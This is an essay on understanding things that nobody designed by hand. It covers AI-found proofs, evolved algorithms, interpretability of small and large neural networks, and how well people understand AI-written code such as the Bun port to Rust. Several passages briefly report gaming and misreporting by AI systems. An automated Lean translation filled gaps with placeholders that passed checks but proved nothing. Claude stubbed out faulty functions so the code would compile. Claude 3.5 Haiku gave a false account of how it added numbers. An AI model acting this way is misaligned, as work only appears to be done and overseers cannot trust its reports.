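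Before May 2026, nobody knew that the conjecture was false, so nobody understood why. Yet experts quickly understood the proof. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check it, says it did not take him long to become convinced. Victor Wang estimates that a reader needs one or two semesters of graduate study in algebraic number theory to follow it. The model's argument used terms that mathematicians already used, and it relied on theorems that humans had already proved. Thompson and Layzell had no such help, because nobody had a theory of whatever stored the length of a pulse.

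Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent on the model's proof. Nobody can test this now, and she acknowledges that there was no particular reason for anyone to bring them together. Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly looked for a counterexample and failed, warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished. Wood also points out that the published success doesn't include the times an AI system has claimed a proof and been wrong. It also helped that the argument was short. Wang thinks people might have been less willing to check the details if it had been a bit longer.

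Software can check a proof without anyone understanding it. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes an automated system that translated the disproof into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step. The translation has 14,831 lines and assumes two earlier theorems, which the researchers compared with the original publications by hand. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes another attempt, which failed. Lean's library lacked the necessary number theory, and the system filled the gap with placeholders that proved nothing but passed the checks, so only someone who knew what the lines were supposed to mean could notice the problem.

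Park argues that the disproof became knowledge only because trained people were there to understand it. His essay calls for US mathematics funding, so he has a reason to stress this, but the nine mathematicians' account supports him. Thomas Bloom writes that the original proof was completely valid and that people still improved it significantly. He gives only "a moderated yes" to whether mathematicians now understand discrete geometry better.

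### Building the explanation into the search

In these cases, people explained the designs, mostly after the search had finished. Some researchers want to make explanation part of the process. In *From Performance to Understanding*, van Stein, Kononova and Bäck (2025) complain that systems which design algorithms with language models rarely show why an algorithm works or which of its components matter. They propose a cycle in which a search generates algorithms, tests measure what each component contributes, researchers describe which kinds of problem each component suits, and the results guide the next search.

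A component's contribution can depend on which other components are present, so removing it alone is not enough to measure it. Suppose an algorithm has two optional components, and its average error is 10 with neither, 6 with only the first, 9 with only the second and 2 with both. The first reduces the error by 4 on its own and the second by 1, but together they reduce it by 8, so the combination accounts for the extra 3. Someone who tested the second component only by itself would probably discard it. Thompson met a similar problem when he clamped cells one at a time. Ten such components have 1,024 combinations, so researchers usually test some and fit a statistical model to predict the rest.

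This would show which components matter and for which problems, which is a large part of how an algorithm works, but not necessarily why a component helps. van Stein and colleagues also admit that current methods cannot fully predict how an untested algorithm will do on a new problem. Their paper is a proposal and has no results yet from the complete cycle.

In *ResearchEVO*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the explanation. Their system first searches for a program that scores well, whether or not anyone could explain it. It then looks up related literature, runs further experiments and writes a paper about the winning program. They tried it on error correction for quantum computers and on neural networks that solve physics equations, and report that neither paper contained an invented citation.

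However, an explanation with real citations can still be wrong. The writing stage has to produce a good account of whatever the search found, so it may give a plausible reason for a feature that has none, as a scientist might for a kludge in a climate model. The experiments provide some protection if they test the explanation's predictions. Nobody gains understanding until someone has read and checked the paper.

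### People who improve things they don't understand

People working without automated search can also produce things that work for reasons nobody knows. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*. Participants tried to make a wheel roll down a track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. Each person had five tries and then passed the last two arrangements, with their speeds, to the next person in a chain of five.

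Placing the weights close to the centre speeds up the wheel by making it easier to set turning, and arranging them unevenly can speed it up by giving it a push at the start. The wheels got faster over the five generations, but later participants were no better than earlier ones at predicting which of two wheels would be quicker. In other chains, participants could also pass on a written theory. Their wheels were no faster, and those who inherited a theory about one of the two effects tended to neglect the other.

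Much like Thompson's genetic algorithm, the participants changed something, measured the result, and passed on what worked. If craftsmen improved bows and boats this way for centuries, never-held understanding is much older than computers, and the impurity in Fogbank is a recent industrial case.

The experiment doesn't quite show that, because the physics of a rolling wheel was already in textbooks and only the people in the chain lacked that understanding. The result is also disputed. Osiurak and colleagues (2021), in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, partly repeated the experiment and found that people's understanding did improve along with the wheel. They conclude that people reason about how a device works while they improve it, rather than just keeping whatever works better.

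If Osiurak and colleagues are right, craftsmen probably understood more than Derex's results suggest, because people who change a thing by hand tend to learn something about it. In Thompson's experiment, an automated search made all the changes, so nobody could learn from making them.

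## Reading a trained neural network and testing whether the reading is right

Training a neural network is another automated search. The people who run it choose the architecture, the training rule and the data, but they don't know which algorithm the finished weights carry out, and they usually can't explain how training arrived at it.

### Whether knowing the recipe is enough

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that knowing the training recipe is a kind of understanding. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. People can read that code, teach it to students and adapt it to other tasks. Someone who had only the trained weights and didn't know how training worked could use them for little beyond the original task.

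They also suggest why the weights may never be as easy to understand as the code. Three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable at tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go at that level. A network that recognises objects has to store many particular facts, and no short description can replace them. Their example is that people know balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them.

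The training recipe is probably the most useful thing to know for engineers who want to build the next network. It is much less useful to a regulator who wants to find out whether a bank's network gives lower scores to people born abroad, because the same code can produce a network that does this or one that doesn't, depending on the data.

Even people who know how a network is trained may be unable to predict how training will go. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, call this *learning opacity*, which is close to what Boge means by opacity about how a network learns. They compare training with complex natural systems, in which small differences at the start can have large effects later. In one experiment they cite, a network learned when its initial weights were drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution, but failed to learn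 when one setting of that distribution was changed.

The weights also affect one another throughout training, because the correction to each weight depends on the current values of the others. Finally, training is sensitive to small changes in the data. In another experiment, researchers altered one training image too slightly for people to see, which changed the trained network's answers for 16 of 30 test images.

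Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because a training method without these properties would no longer learn in the same way. For instance, a network that was not sensitive to its data could not learn from them. This explains why the effect of a change is hard to predict without running the training again. Researchers may still be able to find regularities in a run afterwards, and Stein and Raidl recommend looking for coarser descriptions, as scientists do with other complex systems.

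They also claim that learning opacity is not a matter of cognitive limits. This is harder to accept because, as with any long computation, someone who could carry out billions of steps in her head could foresee a good deal.

### A network that adds on a clock

Researchers have read some small networks almost completely. The best-known example does *modular addition*, the arithmetic people use with clocks. Nine hours after five o'clock is two o'clock, because 14 is 2 more than 12.

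Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. Given two numbers, *a* and *b*, it had to give the remainder *c* when their sum is divided by 113. The researchers trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. The network was a small transformer, the type of architecture used in language models, with 512 neurons (units) in its main layer.

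A programmer would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the sum was 113 or more. The network instead represented each number as a rotation around a circle, which nobody had programmed it to do. The method is easier to follow on a 12-hour clock, with *a* = 5 and *b* = 9.

Each hour is a turn of 30 degrees, so 5 is a turn of 150 degrees and 9 is a turn of 270. The network represents a turn by its cosine and sine, which are −0.866 and 0.5 for the first number and 0 and −1 for the second. It gets the cosine and sine of the combined turn from two identities that students learn in trigonometry:

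cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* = (−0.866 × 0) − (0.5 × −1) = 0.5

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y* = (0.5 × 0) + (−0.866 × −1) = 0.866

These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, which is two o'clock. The network then gives every possible answer *c* a score:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *w* = 2π/12.

Here, *w* is the angle of one hour on the clock, in radians. For *c* = 2, the score is the cosine of one full turn, which is 1, the highest value a cosine can have. The neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, score 0.866, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

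On a clock with 113 hours, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, which is too close to the right answer's score of 1 to be safe. The network therefore uses several circles and adds up the scores. On each circle, one hour is a turn of *w* = 2π*k*/113. Nanda and colleagues found five values of *k*, which they call the *key frequencies*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle with *k* = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 make 112, which is almost a full turn. But it scores badly on some of the other circles, so if all five count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

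### How the researchers supported this account

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that many numbers inside the network rose and fell regularly as *a* or *b* increased. They applied a *Fourier transform*, which splits a series of values into regular waves and measures the strength of each. Almost all the strength was in a handful of the 56 possible frequencies. When they chose suitable weights for the five key frequencies, the cosine formula accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores. Most neurons also closely followed a simple expression in the sines and cosines of one frequency.

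The waves might still have been a by-product that played no part in the answers. To test this, the researchers used *ablation*, which means removing or replacing part of a network and measuring the effect, much as Thompson did when he clamped cells in his circuit. The table gives the network's loss, a measure of error that would be about 4.7 for random guessing.

| What the researchers did | Loss afterwards |
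|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00000024 |
| Replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with the expressions they appeared to follow | 0.00000025 |
| Removed all waves from the final scores except those at the key frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| Let the output use only the sine and cosine signals at the key frequencies | 0.00000012 |
| Removed only those signals | 5.27 |

The network's error fell when the researchers removed everything they considered irrelevant, and it did worse than random guessing when they removed what they considered essential. This is strong evidence for their account of this network, partly because they could test it on every possible input.

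Once they knew the algorithm, the researchers could also trace how it had developed. The network memorised its training pairs early on but kept failing on pairs it hadn't trained on. After thousands more passes through the data, it rather suddenly began to get those right too, a change researchers call *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues measured how well versions of the network from different stages of training did with only the key frequencies, and how well they did without them.

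The clock method had begun to form after about 1,400 passes, but the sudden improvement came only after about 9,400, when training was removing the memorised answers. So people can sometimes explain a training run in outline, despite the properties that Stein and Raidl describe. But Nanda and colleagues had to know the final algorithm first, and they had no general way to predict when such an improvement would come.

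### Recognising the structure

In his essay on mathematics and AI, Park argues that people could decode this network only because they recognised Fourier structure. Someone who had never heard of a Fourier transform could have studied the same weights for months without noticing the clock.

Later work on multiplication supports him. Networks can also learn to multiply modulo 113. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained the same kind of network and found that the usual Fourier transform shows all the frequencies because the numbers are listed in their ordinary order. Earlier researchers had seen all these frequencies, which made it look as though multiplication required a different and much messier algorithm.

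A better order uses *discrete logarithms*, which turn multiplication into addition. With 7 in place of 113, the powers of 3, starting with 3⁰, leave the remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then the pattern repeats. Each number from 1 to 6 therefore matches one exponent from 0 to 5, which is its discrete logarithm. The logarithm of 2 is 2 and the logarithm of 4 is 4. Their sum is 6, which is 0 on a six-hour clock, and 3⁰ is 1, the remainder when 2 × 4 = 8 is divided by 7.

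When Nguyen listed the numbers in this order, four frequencies stood out, and 496 of the 512 neurons each responded almost entirely to one frequency, whereas no neuron did in the ordinary order. The network was apparently using the clock method on the logarithms. Nguyen found similar patterns with ten different primes. However, the mechanism appeared in only about 80 percent of runs that started from different random weights. The evidence is also limited to patterns in the network and includes no ablations like those of Nanda and colleagues.

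The earlier researchers had full access to their networks and used a respectable tool, but they did not know, or at least did not apply, an old idea from number theory. If a network used mathematics that nobody has invented yet, researchers might wrongly conclude that it had no neat algorithm.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the clock method's trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken et al., 2025) describes earlier findings that different training settings lead to different circuits, and proposes a single, more abstract algorithm behind them. Until that proposal has been tested further, it is safer to check each network than to assume that it works like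 those already studied.

### How far these methods reach in large language models

Modular addition is simple enough to describe in one sentence, and the network learned a compact way to do it. A language model also has to store facts about the world, so there may be no short formula for what it does. Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures of training progress applied only to small networks doing this one task.

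The neurons of large networks are also harder to label. In *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Kowalska and Kwaśnicka explain that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things because the network has to represent more things than it has neurons. Researchers therefore look for *features*, patterns of activity, often across many neurons, that each represent one thing, such as a curve in an image. They then look for *circuits*, groups of connected features that do a particular job.

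In March 2025, Anthropic published *circuit tracing*, a method for studying language models. Researchers train a more readable network to imitate the original model's internal steps. For a given prompt, they diagram the features that led to the answer, then test the diagram by intervening in the original model.

Lindsey and colleagues, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and features for Texas became active before it answered Austin. When they replaced these features with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. They reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

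That figure is the researchers' own judgement about one model. Even their successful diagrams left out part of the computation, and each explained the model's answer to only one prompt. Nanda and colleagues' formula, by contrast, covered every possible input to their network.

More recent overviews do not suggest that anyone has closed this gap. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka write that most research addresses only fragments of the original aim of reverse-engineering a whole network. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning it has many intriguing results but little agreement on basic concepts. Park (2026) also thinks that existing tools reveal only fragments of the largest models.

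A partial reading of a network can still be useful. To find out why a model gave a particular answer, an investigator may need to read only the part of the network that produced it. A regulator who wants assurance that a model will never behave in a certain way needs much more, because the cause of that behaviour could be in a part that nobody has read.

### Testing an account that no author can confirm

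The programmer who wondered about the water company's discount could look for a letter and call a retired supervisor. Nobody wrote the weights of a neural network, so nobody can confirm that someone has read them correctly. There is no specification of the algorithm either, only of what the network is supposed to achieve.

Researchers can't rely on a language model to explain how it reached an answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Some features estimated the size of the sum, while others computed that its last digit was 5. When asked how it got the answer, though, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. It had presumably learned that explanation from human writing about arithmetic. A retired programmer can also misremember why she wrote her code a certain way, but she did have a reason when she wrote it.

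Researchers can test their account of a network by using it to predict something they did not use to construct it. Nanda and colleagues, for example, worked out the clock method from the finished network. If the network really used this method, earlier versions of the network should have contained traces of it, and they did. A successful prediction like this is better evidence than another example of the pattern that suggested the account.

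Like Thompson's clamping, interventions can show that a part matters without revealing what it does. Trying a method on a system that people already understand is one way to find out how misleading the method can be. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording did this in *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated a 1970s chip running three video games, including Donkey Kong, and analysed it with methods that neuroscientists use on brains.

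Removing transistors one at a time revealed some that the chip needed for only one of the games. The chip's designers know that its transistors carry out general operations, such as adding binary digits, but someone who knew nothing about chips might have concluded that the transistors needed only for Donkey Kong were specific to that game. The experiment correctly identified which transistors each game needed, but it would have given that person a badly wrong idea of how the chip worked.

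Researchers can build neural networks whose workings they already know. Tracr, a tool that David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers can then test an interpretability method on that network by comparing its results with the original program. If the method fails this test, nobody should rely on it for a network whose workings are unknown. Success is weaker evidence, because weights translated from a program are much tidier than trained weights.

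### Two explanations of the same kind of network

An account of how a network works can pass several tests and still be incomplete, as researchers found with networks that combine rearrangements. Five cards in a row can be rearranged in 120 ways, and making one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as some single rearrangement. The network receives two rearrangements and has to name the single one that has the same effect as making both in order. Mathematicians call a collection like this, together with its rule for combining members, a *group*.

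Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that such a network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the two input matrices, and selects the answer whose matrix fits the product. This would be a natural extension of the clock method, with matrices in place of turns.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up but reached a different conclusion. They thought that each neuron computes something simpler, typically something like whether the second card ends up in the fourth position, and that the network combines the results. According to them, the matrices were nowhere in the weights, and most of the earlier evidence fitted their explanation just as well.

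Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, 2024) found that both groups had noticed something real, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. Five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space can represent the five cards. The matrix for a rearrangement moves these points in the same way as the rearrangement moves the cards. Neurons that follow the matrices in this particular way therefore also respond to where a single card ends up, so the two groups had described different aspects of the same structure.

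The new account also explained a puzzling result from the first study, where networks had learned one set of four-dimensional matrices much more often than another set of the same dimension. Wu and colleagues explained the difference by counting points. The more common set needs 5 points and therefore 5² = 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 points and 100 neurons.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

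Wu and colleagues wanted a test that depended less on judgement. They reasoned that someone who understands a network should be able to prove how accurate it is with less work than trying every input.

Their program first builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates the ideal network's lead, which is the score for the right answer minus the highest score for a wrong one. Then it calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. If the lead is 4 points and the differences can reduce it by at most 3, the right answer must also score highest in the real network. If they could reduce it by 5, the program could not guarantee that the real network gets that input right.

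The researchers trained 100 networks on the card problem. Trying every input took an average of 2.2 seconds per network, and the proof took 0.75. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of the networks and guaranteed nothing for about half. The researchers examined these failures and found that many of the networks did not fit the explanation, for instance because some of the necessary combinations of points were missing. Without the proof, they might have overlooked this gap in their understanding, because all 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier studies described.

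A proof based on Stander and colleagues' explanation guaranteed nothing for any of the networks. The explanation could still be correct, because Wu and colleagues admit that they had to decide how to translate it into a proof and may have made some unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions.

They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where they knew that explanation could not be right, and the results were in the same direction as before. Such interventions may refute an explanation, but passing them supports it only weakly. A successful proof supports it much more strongly, though so far the method has worked only for very small networks. Even here, the reconciliation covers only about half of the networks the researchers trained on this group.

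### When thousands of explanations fit

The two accounts were compatible, so Wu and colleagues could combine them. In other cases, several incompatible explanations might pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this possibility in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for a computer to search the possible explanations systematically.

One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, had learned *exclusive or*, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can build this operation out of simpler ones in several ways. For example, it could compute "either input, but not both", or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both methods always give the same results through different intermediate steps.

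The researchers first searched for parts of the network that could do the whole job alone and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each part as logical operations and found an average of 535.8 per part. That makes about 45,500 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

They also worked in the opposite direction, choosing two algorithms and then looking for places in the network where changing the activity had exactly the effect that one of the algorithms predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each, so these interventions did not settle which algorithm the network used.

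Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the first kind of search rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when one network had to learn several operations at once, presumably because it had less spare capacity, but it did not clearly fall further beyond four operations.

These results may not carry over to language models. The exclusive-or function has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge the difference but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

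Researchers can also accept several good explanations of the same network. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different quantities and make the same predictions, and they use whichever is more convenient. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network could do the same. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over a method whose interventions, critics objected, may activate pathways that a network does not normally use. Defenders replied that the method's explanations were still useful for prediction and control.

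People who want to know how the network actually works will want a way to choose between explanations. In these experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, and combining several kinds of test. If more than one explanation remains, an engineer can look for an input or intervention for which they predict different results, and try it before relying on any of them.

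## Code written by AI that no person has understood

A language model learns to program from code that people wrote, so its programs look like theirs, with sensibly named functions, comments, and familiar solutions to common problems. A programmer can read such a program, unlike a network's weights, but she may be the first person to try. When the military payroll system was new, somebody presumably had a reason for each of its rules. AI-written code may go into use without anyone ever having had what Naur called the theory of the program.

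Code written by AI therefore shares features with both lost and never-held understanding. It may be that no one has ever understood the code, as with Thompson's circuit, but most of the methods for recovering the design of old code still work. An investigator can trace data through the program, record its outputs and propose a purpose for each part. She has no author to ask, only the person who wrote the prompt, who will know what he asked for and perhaps not much more.

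### What carried over when Bun changed language

Bun runs programs written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, and people download it about 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version by hand in a year, in a language called Zig. Zig programmers must write code to release memory that a program no longer needs, and mistakes in doing this made Bun leak memory or crash. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days that May. He thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

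Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and Sumner works there, so his account is a company's account of its own product. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, found the number of a Bun version that had not yet been officially released in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This supports Sumner's statement that Claude Code already runs on the Rust version of Bun, but it doesn't show who understands the code.

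Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the result as a guide. A second document set out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Then up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, two looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. Later rounds fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then the remaining failures in Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks.

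The change added about a million lines. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, one person would need

1,009,272 lines × 10 seconds ÷ 28,800 seconds per day ≈ 350 days

to read them. Sumner says he read a lot of the code next to the original and checked that the reviewing copies were catching discrepancies. He merged the translation 11 days after starting, so he can't have read all of it.

He argues that anyone who understands the Zig code also understands its mechanical translation. This is largely true of the purpose of each part. The translation keeps much of the original's structure, names and comments, so someone who knew which part of the Zig code handled a feature, and why, also knows this about the translation.

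It is less right about how the new code behaves. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that used to work and then broke, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but does something different. For example, one line of Zig checked a condition, and the check itself added a file to a list. Zig runs such a check in every version of the program. Rust runs its closest equivalent only in test versions, and the compiler leaves it out of the version for users, so someone who understood the Zig line would have been wrong about its translation. The instruction to add the file disappeared along with the check, and a feature for web developers stopped working in some projects.

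Some decisions in the Rust version also had no counterpart in the Zig code. The Zig code was a single compilation unit, but Sumner wanted about 100 units in Rust so that it would compile faster. Claude had to decide where to put code with circular dependencies. It wrote those decisions down, but nobody had an understanding of them to carry over from the Zig code.

Bun is a favourable case because people had understood most of the original. If a model writes a program of that size from scratch, people know only what they asked for and what they learned while the model was working.

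### How well people know code they have prompted

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured how well people understand code they write with a language model. Their 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers. Each was given three small Java tasks: removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating an invoice. They programmed one task themselves, did another with a language-model chat, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition, and did not reveal that they would test understanding, so that nobody would study the code unusually closely.

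Once a solution passed its tests, the experimenter planted four faults in it, for instance by changing a plus to a minus. The program for the third task, which participants had never seen, contained five faults. Participants then had to find them without any other tools.

| | Code they wrote | Code they produced with the model | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
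| Average time per fault | 37.1 seconds | 60.4 seconds | 108.5 seconds |
| Estimated time per fault | 32.5 seconds | 41.6 seconds | 87.2 seconds |
| Wrong lines among those marked | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The estimated times come from a statistical model that gives less weight to a few very slow searches and allows for differences in skill and experience. Faults in unseen code took 2.68 times as long to find as faults in people's own code, which is 168 percent longer. One sentence in the paper mistakenly reverses the comparison and gives the difference as "268% longer".

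Prompting evidently left people with a partial understanding. On the estimated times, it gave them

(87.2 − 41.6) ÷ (87.2 − 32.5) ≈ 83 percent

of the advantage over unseen code that writing gave them. The same calculation for the share of faults found gives 61 percent. The gap between written and prompted code is also the less certain of the two. The estimate is that people needed about 22 percent less time for code they had written, but the data are compatible with anything from about 1 to 38 percent.

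The chat saved about ten minutes of programming on average, and searching the resulting code for faults took only half a minute longer, so using the chat was worthwhile for programs this small. But participants also missed about one more fault for every three programs, and in a real product a missed fault could far outweigh the ten minutes saved.

The experiment can't show what happens with larger programs. Each task required a single method, a short named block of code, so participants could read all of it in a minute or two. They used Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model run on the researchers' own hardware with its reasoning mode switched off. Oertel and colleagues think a stronger model could leave people knowing less, because they would have to step in less often, or knowing more, because its code might be closer to what they expect.

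The comparison with unseen code has its own problems. One test had five faults and the other had four. Participants had also spent about 15 minutes on the prompted task and no time on the unseen one, so some of what they gained may have been understanding of the problem rather than the code. People can also find faults from memory. Participants said they had remembered the original for 59 percent of the faults they found in their own code and 34 percent of those they found in the prompted code.

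Ten participants admitted to checking the generated code only superficially. One said of a solution that had passed its tests, "That's a problem for my future self." How participants prompted seems to have affected how quickly they found faults. Those who kept more of the model's code and pasted in more of the task description took longer, but the researchers had not planned this analysis.

### Experiments with larger effects, and with none

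Many programmers now use *coding agents*, systems that edit files themselves instead of offering code in a chat. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 students build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent, and the other half used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the program themselves.

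The people who used the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements than the other group, but did much worse on questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what a given piece was for. When everyone then had to add features with only the chatbot to help, the two groups did about equally well, apparently because the agent's users started from better code but understood it less. Both groups used AI, so the study doesn't show how either approach compares with programming without it.

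In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 mostly junior software engineers two tasks with Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them knew. Those with an AI assistant scored 17 percent lower on a quiz afterwards than those without one, and were not significantly faster at the tasks. According to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*, the gap was largest in the questions on debugging. But the quiz covered the library, so it measured whether the engineers had learned a skill, not whether they understood a particular program.

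Oertel and colleagues summarise two smaller studies that found little or no overall effect on understanding. Qiao and colleagues had 15 people work on an existing program. An AI assistant improved their performance but did not improve or clearly worsen their comprehension of the program. Alakmeh and colleagues studied 21 participants and found no major difference in comprehension between working with and without AI. But participants who let the AI direct the work did well only while they had it, and struggled to explain the work or apply what they had learned in other contexts.

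Both studies had so few participants that they could easily have missed a moderate difference. They don't contradict the larger experiments, but they are a reason not to treat the harm as established for every kind of task. Research on other subjects is also mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one experiment in which ChatGPT improved people's essays without a detectable change in what they learned. It also describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which people who had an AI assistant did better on a later test taken without it. Those gains were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts.

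Shen and Tamkin saw a similar pattern. They sorted participants into six ways of working with the assistant. In the three that involved more thinking, such as asking for explanations, average quiz scores ranged from 65 to 86 percent, compared with 24 to 39 percent in the other three. In Balepur's study, however, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code had the lowest average comprehension. Six people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and they may have asked because they were already confused. In all three studies, participants chose how to use the AI, so the results may reflect more capable or curious people choosing differently.

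### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared releasing immature code to taking on debt. *Technical debt* has since come to mean shortcuts in the code that save time now but make it harder to change later. Storey adds two other kinds of debt. *Cognitive debt* is a shortfall in team members' understanding of their system, and *intent debt* is a lack of written goals, constraints and reasons that people or AI systems could consult.

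A program can have technical, cognitive or intent debt without having the other two. Suppose a bank's rule that blocks payments scoring above 0.85 is in tidy, well-tested code, so it has no technical debt. If nobody on the team can predict the effect of changing the limit to 0.80, the team has cognitive debt. If nobody wrote down why the limit is 0.85, there is also intent debt. Storey expects AI to reduce technical debt, since it is good at tidying code, while cognitive and intent debt build up faster.

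Storey describes cognitive debt mainly as an erosion of shared understanding, which fits a team that once understood its system but not code that nobody ever understood. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) covers both cases by defining cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding that a person or team has and the understanding that their work requires. By that definition, a throwaway prototype may create no debt even if nobody can explain it.

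One paper reviews 76 sources, mostly blog posts and articles by people who work with software. These writers report that gaps in understanding stay hidden while the tests pass and appear when something breaks. One says that a ten-minute repair becomes a four-hour investigation when nobody understands the system. Others describe anxiety, shallower reviews, and new colleagues who can't find anyone to explain the code.

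These reports don't measure how common the problem is. People who write about a problem are more likely to have had it, and Tavantzis and colleagues deliberately don't count how often each complaint occurs. The sources also aren't fully independent, because many respond to a February 2026 blog post by Storey, a co-author of the review. The reports do show what experienced programmers worry about, and the worry about passing tests fits Oertel's experiment, in which every solution had passed its tests before the search for faults began.

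### Whether the model had a theory of the program

If no person had the theory of an AI-written program, perhaps the model did. The abilities Naur had in mind were explaining, justifying and changing a program, and none of them obviously requires a human being. During the Bun port, one copy of Claude wrote code that called a library to close a connection between programs. The code compiled and looked plausible, but another copy pointed out that the library closes such connections a moment after the call, when Rust would already have released the memory. The second copy had seen only the change itself, so it must have worked this out from what it knew about the library and Rust.

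That is a good understanding of a few lines, but Naur was thinking of a team that knows a whole program and stays in charge of it for years. Each copy of Claude worked on a fragment, and anything it learned was lost when its session ended unless it was in the files. The copies also seemed to follow their instructions without keeping the program's purpose in mind. When Sumner asked for all the parts to compile, Claude replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins that compiled but did nothing.

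A defender could reply that people under pressure do this too, and that Sumner stopped it by changing one instruction. More importantly, a model can reread the relevant files in minutes, while a human successor may need months. If it can form an adequate theory whenever someone needs one, it may not matter much that the theory doesn't last. This is plausible for changes that affect a few files. It is less plausible for the knowledge Naur cared about most, the sense of which existing feature a new demand resembles, because that depends on knowing the whole program.

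The people responsible for a program can judge how well they understand it without settling whether the model that wrote it has a theory of it. A theory that only the model has would not improve their understanding unless the model could pass it on to them.

### Asking a model for the reasons afterwards

A team can ask a model to explain the code. Its explanations of how the code works are often useful, and programmers can check them by running the code. But in a new session, even the model that wrote the code no longer has the conversation in which it did so. Unless somebody saved that conversation, the model can only suggest a plausible reason why the code is written that way, as it could for the water company's old discount.

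Even a model that has just produced an answer may describe its reasoning wrongly. In a study by Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have carried the one in an addition problem when it had not. One sum in an older, small model can't establish how often a coding model misreports its reasons, but it shows that a fluent account of the steps can be false without any intention to mislead.

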